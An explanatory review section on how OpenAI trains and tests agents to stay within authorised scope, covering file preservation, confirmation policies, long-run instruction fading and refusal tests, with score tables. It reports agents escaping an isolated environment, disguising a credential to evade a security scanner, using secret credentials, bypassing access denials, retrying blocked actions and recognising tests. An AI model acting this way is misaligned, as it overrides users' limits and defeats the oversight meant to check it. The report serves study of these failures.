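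Yu's airline agents also benefited from the combination. The version trained on airline and retail demonstrations completed 35.0% of tasks without a gate and 40.0% with one, and violations fell from 33.3% of record-changing calls to 10.3%. The gate enforced ten compiled rules, while violations were counted against a separate set of 16 handwritten rules. The test was no more independent than the earlier ones without a gate, but it shows that a trained agent running behind a gate can still break a written rule that the gate fails to enforce.

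## What developers of commercial models report

Companies that sell large models also train them to stay within what a user or operator has authorised, but they publish less about their methods than academic researchers do. OpenAI describes some of its work in system cards, the safety reports released with its new models. The 2026 cards usually name the behaviour that training encouraged and give test scores. They leave out the size of the rewards, the amount of training data and any comparison with the same model without this training.

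### Protecting a user's files

Coding agents can destroy work by following a harmless-sounding request such as "clean the folder". OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the run. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that, to address this, OpenAI used reinforcement learning in which a simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent if it did not revert them.

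On a new test of whether the agent preserves the user's changes, the new Codex model scored 0.88, up from 0.76 for the previous one. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex software telling the agent to settle conflicting edits with the user. OpenAI does not report whether the test included these instructions, so the training may not account for the whole gain.

An agent could earn this reward by never reverting anything. A harder test requires the agent to undo its own changes after a long run and leave the user's work alone. The table gives the scores that OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports for both tests.

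| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Long run: undoes its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Long run: preserves the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the first test but got worse on the long runs, where it scored 0.01 for undoing its own changes and only 0.08 for preserving the user's work. The protection it learned for conflicting edits probably did not carry over to cleaning up after a long run. Learning never to revert anything could explain the first score, but it should also have led the model to preserve the user's work.

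OpenAI later trained its agents directly on that situation. It rewarded them for reverting their own changes while protecting a simulated user's work, so neither leaving everything in place nor deleting everything earned the reward. Scores rose in later models, though those models also differ in many other ways. Even GPT-5.5 scored only 0.57 for preserving the user's work, on cases that OpenAI chose to be challenging.

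### Asking before consequential actions

Until early 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. This policy determined when an agent operating a computer had to ask the user before acting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company instead trained GPT-5.4 to follow confirmation policies given in its prompt. OpenAI supplies one for high-risk actions, and developers who build on the model can supply another.

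OpenAI can therefore correct its policy without retraining the model, and a bank could in principle set its own threshold for confirming payments. Liu and colleagues found that models trained to work without a policy document often kept applying the old policy after new instructions had replaced it, a problem that OpenAI's approach avoids.

GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 on confirming financial transactions, 1.00 on high-stakes communication and 0.94 on other confirmations. GPT-5.2 had the same three scores, so the new method made the policy adjustable without a measured loss of compliance. But OpenAI reports no test in which the same action needs confirmation under one policy but not another, so the scores do not measure how closely the model follows a policy that a developer has changed.

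A model could also score high by asking for confirmation too often. OpenAI tracks unnecessary confirmation requests in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but not in the computer-use test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the effect of a policy in the prompt more clearly. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table shows the rates of unwanted outcomes for Astra, released in September 2026, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without the confirmation policy in the prompt.

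| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. Astra did nearly as well without the policy as with it, except on transactions. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the policy, which may explain why it depended less on the policy text. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the two models also differ in their data and general ability.

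OpenAI does not give completion rates for these tasks. Astra may have found the safe route more often, or it may have stopped work more often, as Yu's airline agent did.

The adjustable policy proved useful again in late September, when OpenAI launched *dots*, Astra-powered agents that work continuously and handle incoming messages. Human testers posing as coworkers and online services found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI revised the confirmation policy, which reduced the problems in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask permission. OpenAI says some known vulnerabilities remain unresolved but are difficult to exploit.

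### Instructions that fade over long runs

An agent that works for hours has more chances to break a rule and more time to find a way around an obstacle. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained for such work. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways existing tests had not captured.

In one case, the user told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the benchmark it was working on included instructions to post them to a public code repository. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of the isolated environment it was running in, then followed the benchmark's instructions. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up, so they had complied partly because they couldn't do anything else.

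In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised a credential so that the scanner would not recognise it.

OpenAI paused access and made several changes. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts, so it trained the new model to remember them. OpenAI says this model stayed aligned for longer, but gives no score and does not describe the training tasks or the reward. The finding fits the explanation Panavas and colleagues proposed for their handbook failures, that a rule's influence weakens over many turns and tool calls.

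The model that disguised the credential knew about the restriction, though, so forgetting cannot explain what it did. It stated in its reasoning, and told the user, that it was getting around the scanner. The agents in Lee and colleagues' workplace scenarios also usually knew about the restriction and continued anyway.

OpenAI also built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the run. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over several weeks. OpenAI introduced the training and the monitor together, so that record does not show how much the training helped.

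### Testing whether Astra respects a refusal

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to the system card, which describes the training in broad outline, OpenAI trained Astra on many examples of how to apply the Model Spec, its published principles for model behaviour, and on specific problems such as using common sense as an agent and resisting prompt injection. OpenAI also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they arose during training on other tasks.

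That penalty resembles the reward shaping in Li and Shi's experiments. OpenAI does not disclose the penalty's size, whether a program or another model decides what counts as unauthorised, or whether the penalty applies to one call or the whole rollout. Each of these choices made a large difference in the published experiments on small models.

The tests are better documented. The table gives the failure rates at each model's highest reasoning setting, without the safeguards used in the released product.

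| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |

In the first test, a second model has just blocked one of the agent's actions and told it not to try anything substantively similar. This is close to the position of an agent behind a gate. Most of Sol's failures were retries of nearly the same command. In the second test, the environment blocks the agent, for example with an "access denied" error, and the stakes are usually low. The third test gives the agent extremely difficult security exercises, with an easier target nearby that it isn't authorized to attack.

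OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training. It built the third after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and did not create matching training tasks. These tests are therefore better evidence of generalisation than the prompt-injection scores for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI measured on data split from the training set. The evidence is still weakened because OpenAI designed both the training and the tests.

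A model may also have a low failure rate on a test because it recognised the test. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of trajectories, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41.1% of its samples at one high reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

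### Stated and unstated limits

Whether Astra respects a limit depends heavily on whether someone has stated it. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. Astra could not reach any real systems.

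Astra considered the scope of the exercise in every trajectory of a subset chosen as likely to show the behaviour. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. A confirmation rule requires the agent to wait for an answer from someone entitled to give one, and Astra had learned to ask more reliably than it had learned to wait for such an answer. The Institute cautions that Astra also often considered whether the environment was simulated, and is still investigating how much this influenced the attacks.

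The tests of dots show a similar difference over time. When something changed partway through a task, such as the user revoking a permission, the agent responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which a permission changed explicitly. In another test, the agent handled a series of related tasks and had to infer each new limit from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. It exceeded the scope of a task in 8.6% of samples when five tasks separated the first from the last, and in 19.7% when ten did. None of these violations was severe.

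The test closest to ordinary use drew on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn, had each model generate a new ending with simulated tools, and used a monitor to flag misaligned behaviour. Serious flags fell from 73 for Sol (0.135% of tasks) to 34 for Astra (0.063%), but Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

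In one flagged case, the user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read messages as that service. In another case, the user asked for fake accounts in a test workspace. Astra was denied access through the normal route, so it wrote the accounts directly into the database. Both actions served the user's goal, but the user had not approved either of them.

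OpenAI attributes much of this behaviour to overeagerness and to a permissive reading of instructions, where the model assumes an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. Many permission rules instead prohibit any action they don't explicitly allow. The banking rule forbids every payment except those to a recipient the user named, so a model that finds no specific prohibition against paying a stranger will make the payment.

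In an earlier replay of the same kind, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 on internal coding tasks, even though GPT-5.5 had the best benchmark score of its generation for avoiding destructive actions. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored the user's limits on what code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of these cases were of low severity.

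### Judging harm instead of permission

OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour by severity. Its serious category covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Grading by severity is a sensible way to decide which cases people should review first, but it does not show whether an action broke a permission rule, since paying a stranger one euro breaks the banking rule just as paying a thousand does.

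For example, the new safeguards on the long-horizon model missed some actions that OpenAI judged to be of low severity, including an attempt to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. The attempt was unauthorised, though it failed and did no damage.

If the training rewards use a similar scale, a model could learn to judge actions by whether they are harmful instead of whether they are permitted. Astra's results are consistent with this. It never attacked the planted target, which would have been a serious violation, but it bypassed 19% of the warnings, which were mostly low-stakes. The warnings may also have been more ambiguous or looked more like ordinary technical faults. A test that varied the harm while keeping the permission fixed could separate these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

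Newer models sometimes score worse than the ones they replace. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than its predecessor on both long-run file tests, and OpenAI reports a slightly lower score for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 on confirming high-stakes communication (0.98 against 1.00). Without details of the training, outsiders cannot tell whether the rewards caused these declines.
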